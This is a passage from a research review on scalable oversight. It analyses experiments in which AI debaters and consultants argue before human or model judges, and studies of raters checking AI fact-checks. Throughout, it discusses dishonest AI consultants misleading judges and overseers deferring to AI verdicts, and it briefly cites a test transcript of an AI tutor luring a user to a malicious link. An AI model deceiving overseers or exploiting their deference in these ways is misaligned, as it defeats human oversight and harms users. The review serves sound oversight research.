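Even on QuALITY stories, debate has not always helped judges. Michael and colleagues describe two earlier experiments by Alicia Parrish and colleagues (2022), in which debates of one or two turns did not significantly improve accuracy. The judges could look at the story for 90 seconds, and may have relied on what they found in it rather than on the arguments. They also couldn't question the debaters or demand another round, so a debater who made a false claim ran less risk of having to defend it.

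## Debates between AI systems: persuasion, prior belief and testimony

In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, judges did better with debate than with consultancy when the experts were people, but not detectably better when the expert role was played by GPT-4. That is a problem for using debate to oversee AI, because AI systems would do the arguing. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, ran a similar test using only AI experts and found a clear advantage for debate.

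### Quotations from a hidden story

The questions, each with two possible answers, again came from QuALITY stories that the judge could not see. GPT-4 Turbo played the experts. For each speech it wrote 16 drafts, and another copy of the model picked the one most likely to persuade the judge. Each debater had 150 words per round, and a lone consultant had 300. Software again verified the quotations. In the main test, 21 people gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions, without being told which verdicts were right.

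The consultant argued for the right answer half the time, so *T* = 2*A* − 1 in every column of the table (own calculation).

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, accuracy | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| People, *T* | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| Language models, accuracy | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Language models, *T* | −0.04 | 0.08 | 0.52 |

Model judges learned almost nothing from a consultant, while people learned a lot. Model judges are cheap enough for large experiments, but this gap is a good reason not to use their results to predict how people would judge.

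People without help answered 60% of questions correctly, but on a separate set of 24 questions. If they scored 60% because they knew 20% of the answers and guessed the rest, then in consultancy people worked out about 45% of the answers they didn't already know, and in debate about 70% (own calculation).

Most of this seems to have come from the quotations. Of the 16 judges who filled in a questionnaire, 81% said they relied mostly on quotes. Model judges were most accurate when the experts could only quote, less accurate when they could quote and argue, and least accurate when they could only argue. An expert defending a wrong answer can make up a plausible account of events, but any quotations have to come from the story itself.

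Khan and colleagues also read every session in which a human judge chose wrongly. In 74% of the wrong consultancy verdicts, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. The judge had gone along with the consultant without any plausible evidence in only 14%. In 67% of the wrong debate verdicts, the honest debater had picked poor quotations. Judges who could question the debaters were about as accurate as those who only read a finished transcript.

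### More persuasive experts

Khan and colleagues then made the experts more or less persuasive, mainly by changing the model and the number of drafts it could choose from. Model judges reached more accurate verdicts when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate ones when consultants were more persuasive.

Because *b* has no effect on accuracy in consultancy, *T* must have fallen as consultants became more persuasive. Dishonest consultants gained more from the extra drafts than honest ones did, perhaps because the models were already good at defending the truth.

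Part of the fall in accuracy is arithmetic, though. Suppose a consultant is honest in 50 of 100 sessions and convinces the judge in 90. Even if the judge believes all 50 honest cases, the consultant has also won 40 dishonest ones, so the judge is right at most 60 times. With the same even split, accuracy can't exceed 1.5 minus the consultant's win rate (own derivation). Debate has no such limit, because when two copies of a model argue against each other, one of them always wins. Accuracy in consultancy was therefore bound to decline once consultants became persuasive enough. The rise in accuracy in debate is more informative because it wasn't bound to happen.

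There is less evidence from human judges. When Khan and colleagues used two weaker models as debaters, human judges were less accurate than in any of the experiments with GPT-4 models, where accuracy ranged from 86% to 92%. This fits the pattern found with model judges.

### Letting the AI choose its side

A real assistant would normally argue for the answer it believes. Kenton and colleagues studied this case using only model judges, on nine tasks that included mathematics, logic, and questions about images and about texts hidden from the judge. Debate beat ordinary consultancy across the tasks. Compared with answering alone, debate clearly helped most judges when the text was hidden, but it helped little or not at all when the judge could see everything the debaters saw. On the image questions, judges did worse with consultancy than with no help, so debate could beat consultancy there without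 helping the judge.

In open consultancy, judges followed the consultant about equally often whether it had chosen the right answer or the wrong one. In the oversight tree, *h* then equals 1 − *w*, and the estimate of *T* is zero (own derivation). As explained earlier, when judges side with the AI most of the time, this estimate mainly reflects the questions the AI gets wrong. Judges caught wrong consultants more often when the researchers had assigned the wrong answer than when the consultant had chosen it. Kenton and colleagues suspect this is because the questions an AI gets wrong by itself are harder than average. If they are right, experiments with assigned answers overstate how well overseers catch an AI's natural mistakes.

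They also tested open debate, in which one debater defends the answer it prefers and an opponent has to attack it. Judges rejected wrong choices far more often than in open consultancy, but they also rejected somewhat more of the right ones. The AI was right 88% of the time on the hidden texts. At that rate, a 5-point loss of accuracy on its right answers cancels a 37-point gain on its wrong ones (own calculation). Open consultancy gave higher overall accuracy on those tasks, though a supervisor who cares mostly about catching errors might still prefer debate.

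### Judges who already have an opinion

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, the judges already had views on the subject, unlike people judging questions about a science-fiction story they haven't read. Of the 68 judges, 34 had mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 had sceptical ones. GPT-4o argued from reference sources over three rounds, and the judges said whether factual claims about the disease were true, and how confident they were, both before and after those rounds. There were 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

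Mainstream judges' accuracy rose from 64.2% to 71.1% in debate and fell from 63.4% to 55.9% in consultancy. Sceptical judges' accuracy rose in both, from 62.0% to 69.0% in debate and from 59.3% to 64.3% in consultancy. Final accuracy was higher in debate than in consultancy by 15.2 points for mainstream judges (*p* < 0.01) and 4.7 points for sceptical judges (*p* = 0.2), so debate's advantage is well supported only for the mainstream group.

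The researchers recorded both answers, so we can see whether each judge's starting belief changed. The table gives numbers of sessions, which we reconstructed from the published percentages.

| First and final answer | Mainstream, debate | Mainstream, consultancy | Sceptical, debate | Sceptical, consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, kept | 129 | 92 | 111 | 98 |
| Right, abandoned | 20 | 52 | 23 | 33 |
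| Wrong, corrected | 36 | 35 | 38 | 44 |
| Wrong, still wrong | 47 | 48 | 44 | 46 |

Debate's whole advantage over consultancy came from judges keeping more of their right answers. They abandoned 15% of their right answers in debate and 31% in consultancy. They corrected their wrong answers at about the same rate in both, 45% in debate and 46% in consultancy.

The consultancy sessions also show why a correction may not involve any checking. Judges changed their answer 164 times, 133 of them towards the consultant's position. The consultant had argued for the truth in 62 of the 79 cases where judges corrected a wrong answer, and for a falsehood in 71 of the 85 cases where they abandoned a right one. A judge who finds most one-sided arguments convincing will make both kinds of change.

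Selective deference explains the numbers quite well, without assuming that judges checked anything. Judges whose first answer was wrong accepted the consultant's correct advice 75% of the time. If judges either knew the answer or guessed, 63% of their correct first answers were lucky guesses. If they had given up lucky guesses at the same 75% rate and never given up answers they knew, they would have yielded to wrong advice 47% of the time. They actually yielded 51% of the time (own calculation).

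Corrections made against the consultant's advice are better evidence. In 90 sessions the consultant supported a judge's wrong first answer, and in 17 of them (19%) the judge still ended up right. But judges also dropped 14 of 135 right answers (10%) that the consultant had supported, so some people change their minds for no good reason. The difference between the two rates is 8.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −1 to 18 (own calculation, treating sessions as independent).

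For debate, the same assumptions give *k* = 0.26, *T* = 0.40 and *v* = 0.19, with an interval for *v* of roughly 0.06 to 0.31 (own calculation). Debate judges apparently did learn something that correlated with the truth. They may have learned it from the content of the evidence, or from GPT-4o sounding more assured or citing more studies when it defended the true side. The before-and-after answers don't show which. The judges also wrote a justification for each final answer, and researchers could code these justifications for whether they engage with the evidence.

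The split between knowledge and verification is less reliable here than in the other experiments because the researchers recruited these judges for their opinions. In debate, judges with low initial confidence corrected 62% of their wrong answers, while those with high confidence corrected 33%. The calculation treats every wrong first answer as a guess, but many were evidently beliefs.

When a consultant argued against a correct first answer, sceptical judges gave it up less often than mainstream judges (25 of 64 sessions versus 46 of 76; *p* ≈ 0.01, own calculation, again treating sessions as independent). They also rejected the consultant's support for a wrong first answer more often. This looks like a general reluctance to believe the consultant, which could make them less accurate with a usually reliable assistant.

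The researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-4o as the judge, playing characters with the participants' demographics and beliefs. These judges were 78.5% accurate in debate, compared with 70.1% for people, but they imitated the participants poorly. They agreed with the human verdict in 66% of debates, while two judges deciding independently with those accuracies would agree in about 61% (own calculation). The researchers tested claims about climate change only with model judges, so the findings about people are limited to COVID-19.

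### A critique as testimony or as something to check

If an AI's criticism is "There is a bug when the input is zero", a judge can treat it as testimony and decide whether to believe it, or treat it as a suggestion and try zero. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, looked for this difference in the written reasoning of model judges.

Nothing was hidden from these judges. A stronger model, the proposer, solved a programming problem or a puzzle from ARC-AGI-2, in which one has to infer a rule from examples of coloured grids. A weaker judge saw the problem and the solution and had to accept or reject it. In debate, a critic also stated whether it agreed with the solution, and why. The comparison was open consultancy, with only the proposer arguing. Debate improved the judge's score by 14 to 16 points in three pairs of models and made no detectable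 difference in two. (The score, macro-F1, averages performance on right and wrong solutions, so that a judge can't do well by accepting everything.)

To classify the judges' reasoning, the researchers gave transcripts and a questionnaire to another model, Claude Opus. The model recorded verification when the judge did its own work, such as tracing the program or constructing a counterexample. It recorded a shortcut when the judge relied on the transcript instead, for example by restating a debater's claim as though that were a check. Another label covered judges who checked a solution only within the proposer's framing, such as by running the proposer's examples.

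One program had to build a tree with a given total of subtree sizes, but it accepted some totals that no tree can have. Without a critic, the judge retraced the sample inputs from the problem and approved the program. When a critic pointed out the smallest possible total, the judge derived that minimum itself, tried an input that broke the program, and rejected the program. In another case, a critic correctly said that a program failed when the input was zero. The judge drew up a table of checks that wrongly showed the program having a special rule for zero, and approved the program with 99% confidence.

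The table shows the reviewer's verification rates, which cover only correct verdicts, alongside estimates of *T*. Here "siding with the AI" means accepting the proposer's solution. We calculated the *T* values from the published error rates, assuming the proposer was right equally often in both formats.

| Debater and judge | Verification rate, consultancy / debate | Judge's *T*, consultancy / debate | Critic's own *T* |
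|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 99% / 98% | 0.35 / 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 88% / 91% | 0.50 / 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 100% / 100% | 0.26 / 0.52 | 0.46 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 82% / 31% | 0.52 / 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 67% / 53% | 0.46 / 0.46 | 0.46 |

Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps if the critic is better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions and the judge checks what the critic says. Neither condition held in the last two of the five pairs of models. Because the conditions failed together, the results can't show whether both are necessary.

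The last column suggests that the judges in the three successes may have copied the critic's verdict. In each case, the judge's *T* in debate was close to the critic's, as it would be if the judge had copied. The gpt-oss judge, which supposedly treated the critique as testimony, did noticeably better than its critic, so it can't have copied the critic's verdict every time. The evidence that the judges in the successful pairs checked the critique therefore comes from the transcript labels.

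Those labels have some weaknesses. They record whether the judge did work of its own, which is closer to an attempt to check than to verification as defined here. No person spot-checked them. The reviewer also belonged to the same model family as the judge with the highest rates, though a Qwen judge scored nearly as high. The judge's written reasoning may not be what produced its verdict. Still, a reviewer's general leniency would not easily explain a fall from 82% to 31% in one judge.

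Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first message. In the three successful pairs, judges who saw only the solution and this message gave the same verdict as judges who saw the full debate on 94% to 99% of questions. Kenton and colleagues likewise found no significant effect of cutting debates from three rounds to one. It is unclear whether this holds for people. None of the human judges who answered Khan and colleagues' questionnaire said they usually decided after the first round, and 44% wanted more than three rounds. Later rounds might matter more if the AI systems were trained to win debates, which Elasky and colleagues did not test.

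The benefit of debate depended heavily on how well the judge did without a critic. For the larger Qwen pair, giving the judge simpler instructions cut debate's advantage from 14.0 to 7.3 points, and replacing the judge with a model as strong as the debaters cut it to 3.3. Scores in debate barely moved, and the advantage shrank because the judges became better at evaluating a solution without a critic.

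### Non-programmers judging code

Studying how people judge arguments they can't fully follow would be more informative. The abandoned New York University project of 2024 set out to do this by asking five non-programmers which of two outputs a piece of code would produce. They had help from debating AI systems or a single consultant, and they could search the web.

The researchers stopped after two pilots, each with ten debates and ten consultancies. On easy questions, judges usually saw through the models' weak arguments for wrong answers, even in consultancy. On harder questions, the models on both sides made too many mistakes. The researchers concluded that the experiment no longer represented the situation they cared about, in which an AI understands far more than the judge and can exploit that advantage. They did not count this as evidence against debate.

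High accuracy in consultancy can therefore be a bad sign for an experiment. A *T* near 1 may only mean that the liar is incompetent, and it would carry over to a better liar only if the judges are good at checking. The judges visited fewer than one website per session on average, so there is little sign that they researched the answers.

### The source of debate's advantage

Much of debate's advantage over consultancy seems to be that it protects judges from being misled by hearing only one side. The COVID-19 judges corrected no more errors in debate than in consultancy, but they kept more of their right answers. The Opus judge in the code and logic study wrongly accepted 16.0% of all puzzle solutions when it saw the solution alone, 27.7% after the proposer had also defended it, and 18.5% in a full debate. The defence helped the judge recognise right solutions, but on wrong ones the critic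 mostly undid the proposer's influence. In the story experiments, debate also revealed passages that were hidden from the judge.

An experiment can't separate these effects by comparing debate only with consultancy. It also needs a baseline group of judges who see the same question and evidence but no arguments. When judges already have all the evidence, as in many of Kenton and colleagues' tasks, those who see a debate have so far had trouble doing better than this baseline group.

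The public data from Elasky and colleagues include such a baseline, since judges also assessed each solution on its own. One could treat the critic as the AI that the judge oversees, and count how often the judge is right when the critic is wrong. A judge who always copied the critic would never be right on these questions. The critic was wrong on about 104, 199 and 234 questions in the three programming pairs, enough for a useful estimate, but on only about 11 and 26 in the two puzzle pairs (own calculation). Comparing these verdicts with the same judge's verdicts before it saw the critique would show how many of the critic's mistakes the judge caught and how many it adopted.

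The COVID-19 data are also public. Researchers could use the individual sessions to test whether *T* and *b* differ between people as well as between the two groups, though an average of 6.6 consultancies per person is too few to learn much about any individual. They could start by reading the justifications of the 17 judges who corrected a mistake that the consultant had endorsed. Judges who identified a flaw in the consultant's evidence probably checked it, while distrust better explains the corrections by judges who wrote only that the consultant sounded evasive.

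## Raters who see an AI's verdict, its evidence, or only part of its work

Everyday supervision is usually simpler than the debate experiments, in which judges listened to arguments. A rater reads something an AI wrote, marks it right or wrong, and may get help from a second AI. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues tested how much of the second AI's work the rater should see in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025).

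The raters, online workers with no special training, judged whether 1,918 sentences from replies by Google's Gemini were accurate. They could search the web. Three trained fact-checkers per sentence provided the reference answers. The second AI, a version of Gemini trained for fact-checking, split each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence and took the majority verdict. Its confidence was the share of valid runs that agreed with that verdict.

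### Sending people the uncertain cases

The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences, individual raters on 75.1%, and a majority vote of the raters on 80.6%. Jain and colleagues then let the AI decide wherever its confidence was above 62%, and used the raters' vote on the other 280 sentences. On those 280, the vote was right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. The combination was right on 89.3% of all the sentences.

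The gain is small because people decided only 15% of the cases. Of the AI's roughly 236 mistakes, about 125 were on sentences where it was confident, so no person's judgement could correct them (own calculation). The researchers also chose the threshold using the same sentences they used to measure the gain, which probably overstates the gain slightly.

Routing also makes deference much less profitable, which helps anyone trying to measure verification. Over all the sentences, a rater who always took the AI's verdict would go from 75.1% to 87.7%. On the 280 uncertain ones, a new group of unaided raters scored 67.3%, so always taking the AI's verdict would have cost them about 7 points. (One caption in the paper gives 69.3%, but 67.3% is the figure that fits the paper's other results.)

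Selective deference would still have raised accuracy slightly. The unaided raters were right on 71.3% of the sentences the AI got right and 61.5% of those it got wrong. Assuming they either knew the answer or guessed, they knew it for 23% of the sentences the AI got wrong. If they had kept those answers and deferred on all other sentences, they would have scored 69.6%, a gain of 2.3 points (own calculation). Here, knowing (*k*) includes whatever raters could find with their own web searches.

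### Six views of the same work

Jain and colleagues showed different groups of raters different parts of the AI's output. "Evidence" means the quotations the AI selected, with links. In the debate version, raters saw two full outputs arguing for opposite verdicts.

The table covers the 280 uncertain sentences. Verification and siding are calculated with the formula that uses separate baselines for when the AI was right and when it was wrong, assuming that raters verify and side equally often in both cases (own calculation). Accuracies marked "about" are reconstructed from the published averages and regression coefficients.

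| What raters saw | Right when the AI was right | Right when the AI was wrong | Verification, *v* | Siding, *b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% | 0 (by definition) | 0.50 (by definition) |
| Search results | about 71% | about 65% | 0.04 | 0.47 |
| Search results and evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 0.17 | 0.57 |
| Verdict and confidence | about 78% | about 53% | 0.01 | 0.61 |
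| Everything except confidence | 86% | about 44% | 0.03 | 0.75 |
| Debate | about 69% | about 59% | −0.07 | 0.50 |

Showing raters search results with evidence was the only condition that significantly improved overall accuracy, to 73.3% (*p* = 0.023). These raters did better when the AI was right and no worse when it was wrong. Under the tree's assumptions, they verified about 17% of the answers they would not have found alone (95% interval roughly 3% to 31%, own calculation).

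Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did even better when the AI was right, but much worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. These results don't fit selective deference, which would have made them right on every sentence the AI got right and on only 23% of those it got wrong. They sided with the AI often but far from always. Their overall score of 69.8% is almost exactly what selective deference would produce, but the match is a coincidence.

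The full output contained the same quotations as the evidence display, so raters who saw it could have matched the evidence group by ignoring the rest. Perhaps they checked less once they had a verdict and an argument for it. The evidence for a rise in siding with the AI is stronger than the evidence for a drop in verification, because the two estimates of *v* have wide, overlapping intervals and the groups' overall scores did not differ significantly.

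The AI still influences raters who don't see its verdict, because it chose the quotations they read, and a one-sided choice can suggest a verdict. But an AI can also draw the wrong conclusion from good quotations, and a rater who sees only the quotations may then get it right. Jain and colleagues recorded whether the final verdict was correct but not whether each quotation was sound, so the size of either effect is unknown.

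Debate neither helped nor misled the raters much. The debate display had twice as much text as the next longest one, and the model had not been trained to argue both sides, so the raters may have ignored the debate. They could also search the web, whereas in the story experiments, where debate helped most, the judges could see only what the experts chose to quote.

Raters took longer per sentence with every kind of help than without it. They took longest when they saw only the search results, which didn't make them significantly more accurate.

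### Practice and pay

In a later round, open to people who had taken part before, evidence no longer improved raters' scores. Unaided raters scored 74.1% on the 280 sentences. Raters who saw everything, including the AI's confidence, scored 70.0%, significantly below the unaided group (*p* = 0.004).

An unaided score of 74.1% implies a *k* of 0.48, up from 0.35 in the earlier round (own calculation). Practised raters had probably learned to find the evidence that the AI had been finding for them. If so, the evidence display mainly made up for poor searching. That helps new raters, but we can learn little from it about whether people could check an AI whose evidence they would struggle to find or understand.

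Jain and colleagues also offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay for being at least 80% accurate. With the bonus, unaided raters were right on 67% of the sentences the AI got wrong, compared with 61% without it. Raters who saw the AI's evidence, reasoning and verdict were right on only about 40% of those sentences even with the bonus (own calculation from the published coefficient). Laziness therefore probably doesn't fully explain why they sided with the AI.

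### Telling people that the AI has withheld its verdict

A system can also show its verdict only when it is confident. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021) found that accuracy then depends on whether people learn that the AI has deferred to them and whether they see its prediction. The paper questioned the assumption, which planners often make, that people who don't see a verdict will decide as they would have without an AI.

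In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) had 259 clinicians read the records of patients with acute respiratory failure and decide whether to treat each of three possible causes. On the decisions where the AI's predictions were mostly wrong, the clinicians were right 62% of the time without the AI and 50% when they saw its predictions. Replacing those predictions with the message "the model defers to you" recovered part of the lost accuracy, but the clinicians then left more conditions untreated than they did without the AI.

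Participants had ticked a box confirming that a withheld prediction could be either that the patient had the condition or that the patient didn't. Some may still have taken the missing prediction as a sign that there was nothing to treat. In terms of the oversight tree, people can side with what they imagine the AI predicted.

This was also an unusually favourable test of withholding, because Jabbour and colleagues used the true diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide, so the system hid every wrong one. A real system would have to use something like the AI's confidence instead, so it would show people some of the AI's mistakes.

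### Two suggested answers

Routing by confidence misses errors the AI makes with high confidence, so how well it works depends on how well confidence predicts errors. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* tested it on a much wider range of questions, including puzzles, graduate-level science, long stories and transcripts in which an AI might be deceiving its user. GPT-5-mini alone was right on 68.9% of the main test questions, and the best way of combining it with unaided people reached 69.3%. The AI was wrong and people's majority answer was right on only 8.9% of questions, and the AI's confidence did not identify those questions well. On the deception transcripts, its confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

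On the 122 low-confidence questions discussed earlier, people saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. They adopted a suggestion 77.0% of the time when the AI was right and 61.0% of the time when it was wrong.

Both figures include answers that people would have given anyway, so neither is a siding rate. Unaided people were right on 43.5% of the questions the AI got right. If the suggestions always included the right answer, at least that share of unaided answers would also have counted as adoption, so seeing the suggestions can explain at most about 33 of the 77 points.

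The gap between 77% and 61% isn't evidence of checking either. People could produce it by accepting suggestions without thought 54% of the time and otherwise answering as they would have alone. If their unaided answers matched the suggestion 50% of the time when the AI was right and 15% of the time when it was wrong, they would adopt 77% of correct suggestions and 61% of wrong ones without examining any (own calculation).

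Adoption also seems to mean taking either of the two suggestions, since 22.0% of the people who adopted one when the AI's main answer was wrong were still right. About 30 of the 56 right answers to those questions came from people who took a suggestion (own calculation). The measure is even harder to interpret for the deception transcripts, where people answered yes or no to whether the AI's behaviour was suspicious. Two different suggestions cover both options, so every answer would count as adoption. These yes-or-no questions made up 17 of the 122.

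The researchers have unaided answers to the same 122 questions from other people. They could count how often those answers match a suggestion and subtract that rate from the rate among people who saw the suggestions, much as the card experiment did by hiding some of the advice. They would then know how much the suggestions changed people's answers, but they still couldn't distinguish siding with a suggestion from verifying it.

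In the paper's qualitative analysis, suggestions seemed to help when they shortened a long search, for example by giving a reader of a long story a particular claim to look up. On the 16 story questions, individual accuracy rose from 35% to 54%. But the AI's main answer was right on 62.5% of these, so people would have improved even more by copying it. People also tended to focus on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was right, which looks more like taking a side than checking both.

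### Dividing the question into parts

In another version of the experiment, GPT-5-mini split each question into about nine parts, answered them, and asked people for help with any part where its confidence was below 0.8. People answered about a fifth of the parts, and the model combined all the answers into a final one.

| Accuracy on low-confidence questions | Unaided | Two suggestions | Divided into parts |
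|---|---|---|---|
| AI right (46 questions) | 43.5% | 60.9% | 35.8% |
| AI wrong (76 questions) | 19.3% | 24.6% | 20.5% |

Dividing the question into parts avoided the uneven gains that came with the suggestions, but only because it produced no gains overall. The interface showed people the model's proposed answers to the parts and hid only the final answer. The paper nevertheless suggests that people rely on the AI less when they answer parts of a question without seeing the model's answers.

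The method helped most with questions that required several separate facts. On 20 such questions, the majority answer was right 55% of the time, compared with 45% for unaided people and 30% for the AI. People handled nearly half of the parts, and they could look up each part. This is plausibly verification, although 20 questions is a very small sample.

Scores on the story questions also rose, from 37.5% to 62.5%, but people handled only 0.5% of the parts. The final score was the same as the AI's own, so the improvement came from letting the AI answer.

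The divided version got every question about the deception transcripts wrong. In one transcript, an AI tutor tried to get its user to click a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. The model divided this into ten questions about weeds, groundcover and keeping cats away. None was about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously, so a person could have answered all ten correctly without judging the tutor's behavior.

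In this set-up, the oversight tree describes the person only indirectly, because the AI writes the final answer. The AI can misuse a person's correct contribution or reach the right answer despite a wrong one. To estimate *v*, researchers would have to score people's answers to the individual parts.

### More agreement about used cars

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, 240 people judged whether the asking prices in used-car listings were reasonable or too high. The AI, GPT-5.1, gave one verdict based on the photographs, another based on the specifications and an overall one based on both. Some participants saw only the overall verdict. Others also saw the two separate verdicts, an explanation, or both. Three car experts set the correct answers, and the researchers chose the listings so that the overall verdict was right on exactly 75% of them.

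The table breaks down the rise in accuracy from 61.8% with the plainest display to 66.9% with the fullest. The last two rows are this report's calculations.

| | Overall verdict only | All verdicts, with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice | 67.8% | 77.4% |
| Overrode wrong advice | 43.8% | 35.4% |
| Truth-tracking, *T* | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Siding, *b* | 0.64 | 0.74 |

The AI was right on three quarters of the listings. On those, participants followed its advice 9.6 percentage points more often, which added 7.2 points to their overall accuracy. On the other quarter, they overrode its wrong advice 8.4 points less often, which took away 2.1 points and left a net gain of 5.1. If the AI had been right only 25% of the time, the same two changes would have lowered accuracy by 3.9 points, and they would have cancelled out at an AI accuracy of about 47% (own calculation). Even with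 the fullest display, people scored 8 points less than they would have by always agreeing with the AI.

The fuller display may also have helped people slightly in telling good advice from bad, but this is uncertain because each person saw only four wrong verdicts. The 95% interval for the change in *T* runs from about −0.09 to 0.11 (own calculation, treating trials as independent). Nobody judged the listings without the AI, so the small amount of truth-tracking could come entirely from what people already knew about cars.

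Showing the separate verdicts had most of its effect on listings where the verdicts agreed. On those listings, it raised the rate of following right advice from 70.8% to 80.0% and cut the rate of overriding wrong advice from 37.5% to 25.0%. It made almost no difference when the verdicts conflicted. People seem to have treated agreement as confirmation, although the researchers had arranged for the AI to be right equally often whether or not the verdicts agreed. Both verdicts also came from the same model, so they could easily share a mistake.

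This arrangement makes the result about agreement convincing, but it leaves open whether people could use conflict as a warning, because conflict predicted nothing in this experiment and participants never learned which of their answers were right.

### Evidence about the question

The evidence display in the fact-checking study gave raters quotations relevant to the claim. The explanations in the car study were based on photographs and specifications already on the screen, so people could learn more from them about the AI's thinking than about the car. This difference probably matters more than the amount of information. Of the displays in these three studies, only the quotations without a verdict have reasonably good evidence of raising *v*, and only for raters without much practice. Displays that included the AI's conclusion mostly raised *b*, though the published figures aren't enough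 to classify the effect of the two suggestions.

Raters who see the verdict may still look at the evidence if it is easy enough to reach. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, had 208 people assess an AI's verdicts on claims from fact-checking websites. The verdict was always visible, and two passages of evidence were one click away in the same window. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis that includes the study, 64% of participants opened both passages for every claim, and three people opened none. In the lungs-and-skin experiment, where the sources were links to outside pages, most participants never opened one.

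These are again attempts to check, and participants knew they were in a study about judging an AI. They also used the evidence less when the AI gave an explanation in ordinary language. People can apparently use an explanation in place of the evidence it describes, which would help explain the poor results with the full output in the fact-checking study.

Warren and colleagues first planned to ask people whether each claim was true. In trial sessions, people often read the evidence and paid little attention to the AI. The researchers wanted to study how people use the AI's output, so they instead had people choose between using its prediction and doing more research, and limited them to five minutes per claim. Only a few people took part in the trial sessions, but their behaviour suggests that showing overseers the evidence and asking them about the claim instead of the AI is an easy way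 to encourage verification.

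## Is checking all-or-nothing or a matter of degree?

In the oversight tree, an overseer either verifies an answer or fails to, but real checks often end in between. For example, a judge might read a quotation that fits the consultant's answer fairly well, get an evasive reply to a question, and finish 65% sure. The tree has to count this judge as having either verified the answer or had no evidence, and neither is accurate. This is the main objection to processing trees, and it affects the meaning of the estimates of *T* in earlier sections.

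### Sensitivity and bias

Signal detection theory is the usual alternative. It assumes that a check gives the overseer evidence for the AI's answer that varies continuously in strength. Right answers tend to produce stronger evidence than wrong ones, but a wrong answer can sometimes look more convincing than a right one. The overseer accepts the answer if the evidence exceeds a cutoff.

In the simplest version, the evidence follows one bell curve when the AI is right and another, equally wide, when it is wrong. Sensitivity, *d*′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. An overseer with a *d*′ of zero can't tell right answers from wrong ones. Bias, *c*, is the position of the cutoff relative to the midpoint between the curves. An overseer with a negative *c* accepts answers readily, and one with a positive *c* is hard to convince.

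Let *H* be the share of right AI answers that the overseer accepts, and *F* the share of wrong ones. Then:

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

The function *z* turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so *z*(0.5) = 0, *z*(0.84) is about 1 and *z*(0.16) is about −1.

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose signal detection as a framework for human oversight in general. It applies easily to the consultancies about hidden stories, in which judges accepted about 88% of honest human consultants' answers and 40% of dishonest ones'. These figures give *d*′ = 1.18 + 0.25 = 1.43 and *c* = −0.46, a moderate ability to tell true cases from false ones and a clear tilt towards accepting (own calculation). When GPT-4 was the consultant, *d*′ was 1.77 and *c* was +0.24, so judges were better at telling true cases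 from false ones and harder to convince. The tree led to the same comparison.

For the human consultants, the tree gives *T* = 0.48 and *b* = 0.77 (from the rounded percentages). Each model has two free parameters and matches the two acceptance rates exactly, so these data can't show which model is right.

The choice between them still matters. In the tree, *T* equals *H* − *F* and doesn't depend on how readily a judge sides with the consultant. If evidence is graded, a judge with a *d*′ of 1.43 would have an apparent *T* of 0.52 with the cutoff at the midpoint, but only 0.19 if they accepted 80% of false cases (own calculation). Two groups could therefore differ in *T* just because one was more willing to accept.

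This suggests another reading of a result from Khan and colleagues, whose model judges became less accurate as consultants became more persuasive. The tree implies that *T* fell, but on the graded account, persuasive consultants may only have moved the judges' cutoff. If judges with a *d*′ of 1.43 went from accepting 88% of true cases to 95%, their accuracy would drop from 74% to 68% with no loss of sensitivity (own calculation).

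Other results hold under either model. The raters whom Jain and colleagues asked to check Gemini's sentences still did best when they saw evidence without a verdict. Their *d*′ was 1.18 with search results and evidence, compared with 0.86 without help and 0.93 with everything except the AI's confidence (own calculation).

### Changing the readiness to accept

To tell the models apart, researchers need to test the same overseers at several levels of readiness to accept an answer. They could vary the payoffs, for example by raising the penalty for accepting a false answer. Plotting *H* against *F* at each level gives a receiver operating characteristic, or ROC. The tree predicts a straight line, *H* = *F* + *T*, because extra siding adds equally to both rates, while signal detection predicts a curve. Both pass through the observed point for human consultancy but differ on either side of it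 (own calculation).

| False cases accepted | True cases accepted, tree | True cases accepted, signal detection |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 49% | 18% |
| 5% | 53% | 41% |
| 20% | 68% | 72% |
| 40% | 88% | 88% |
| 52% | 100% | 93% |

The tree predicts that very strict judges will still accept nearly half of the true cases, because they have verified them, whereas signal detection predicts that they will reject most of these too. The tree also predicts that even the most trusting judges will accept no more than 52% of false cases.

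The predictions differ most where data are scarcest. At 1%, judges would accept a false case about once in 100 dishonest sessions. In the middle of the table, the predictions are only a few points apart, a gap too small for an experiment with about 50 honest and 50 dishonest consultancies to detect.

Confidence ratings give the same kind of curve with less work. Researchers can count a verdict as acceptance only if the judge gave the consultant's answer a probability of at least 95%, then repeat the count at 80% and lower thresholds, plotting a point for each. Michael and colleagues recorded judges' probabilities at every turn and released them, so anyone could draw these curves for debate and consultancy.

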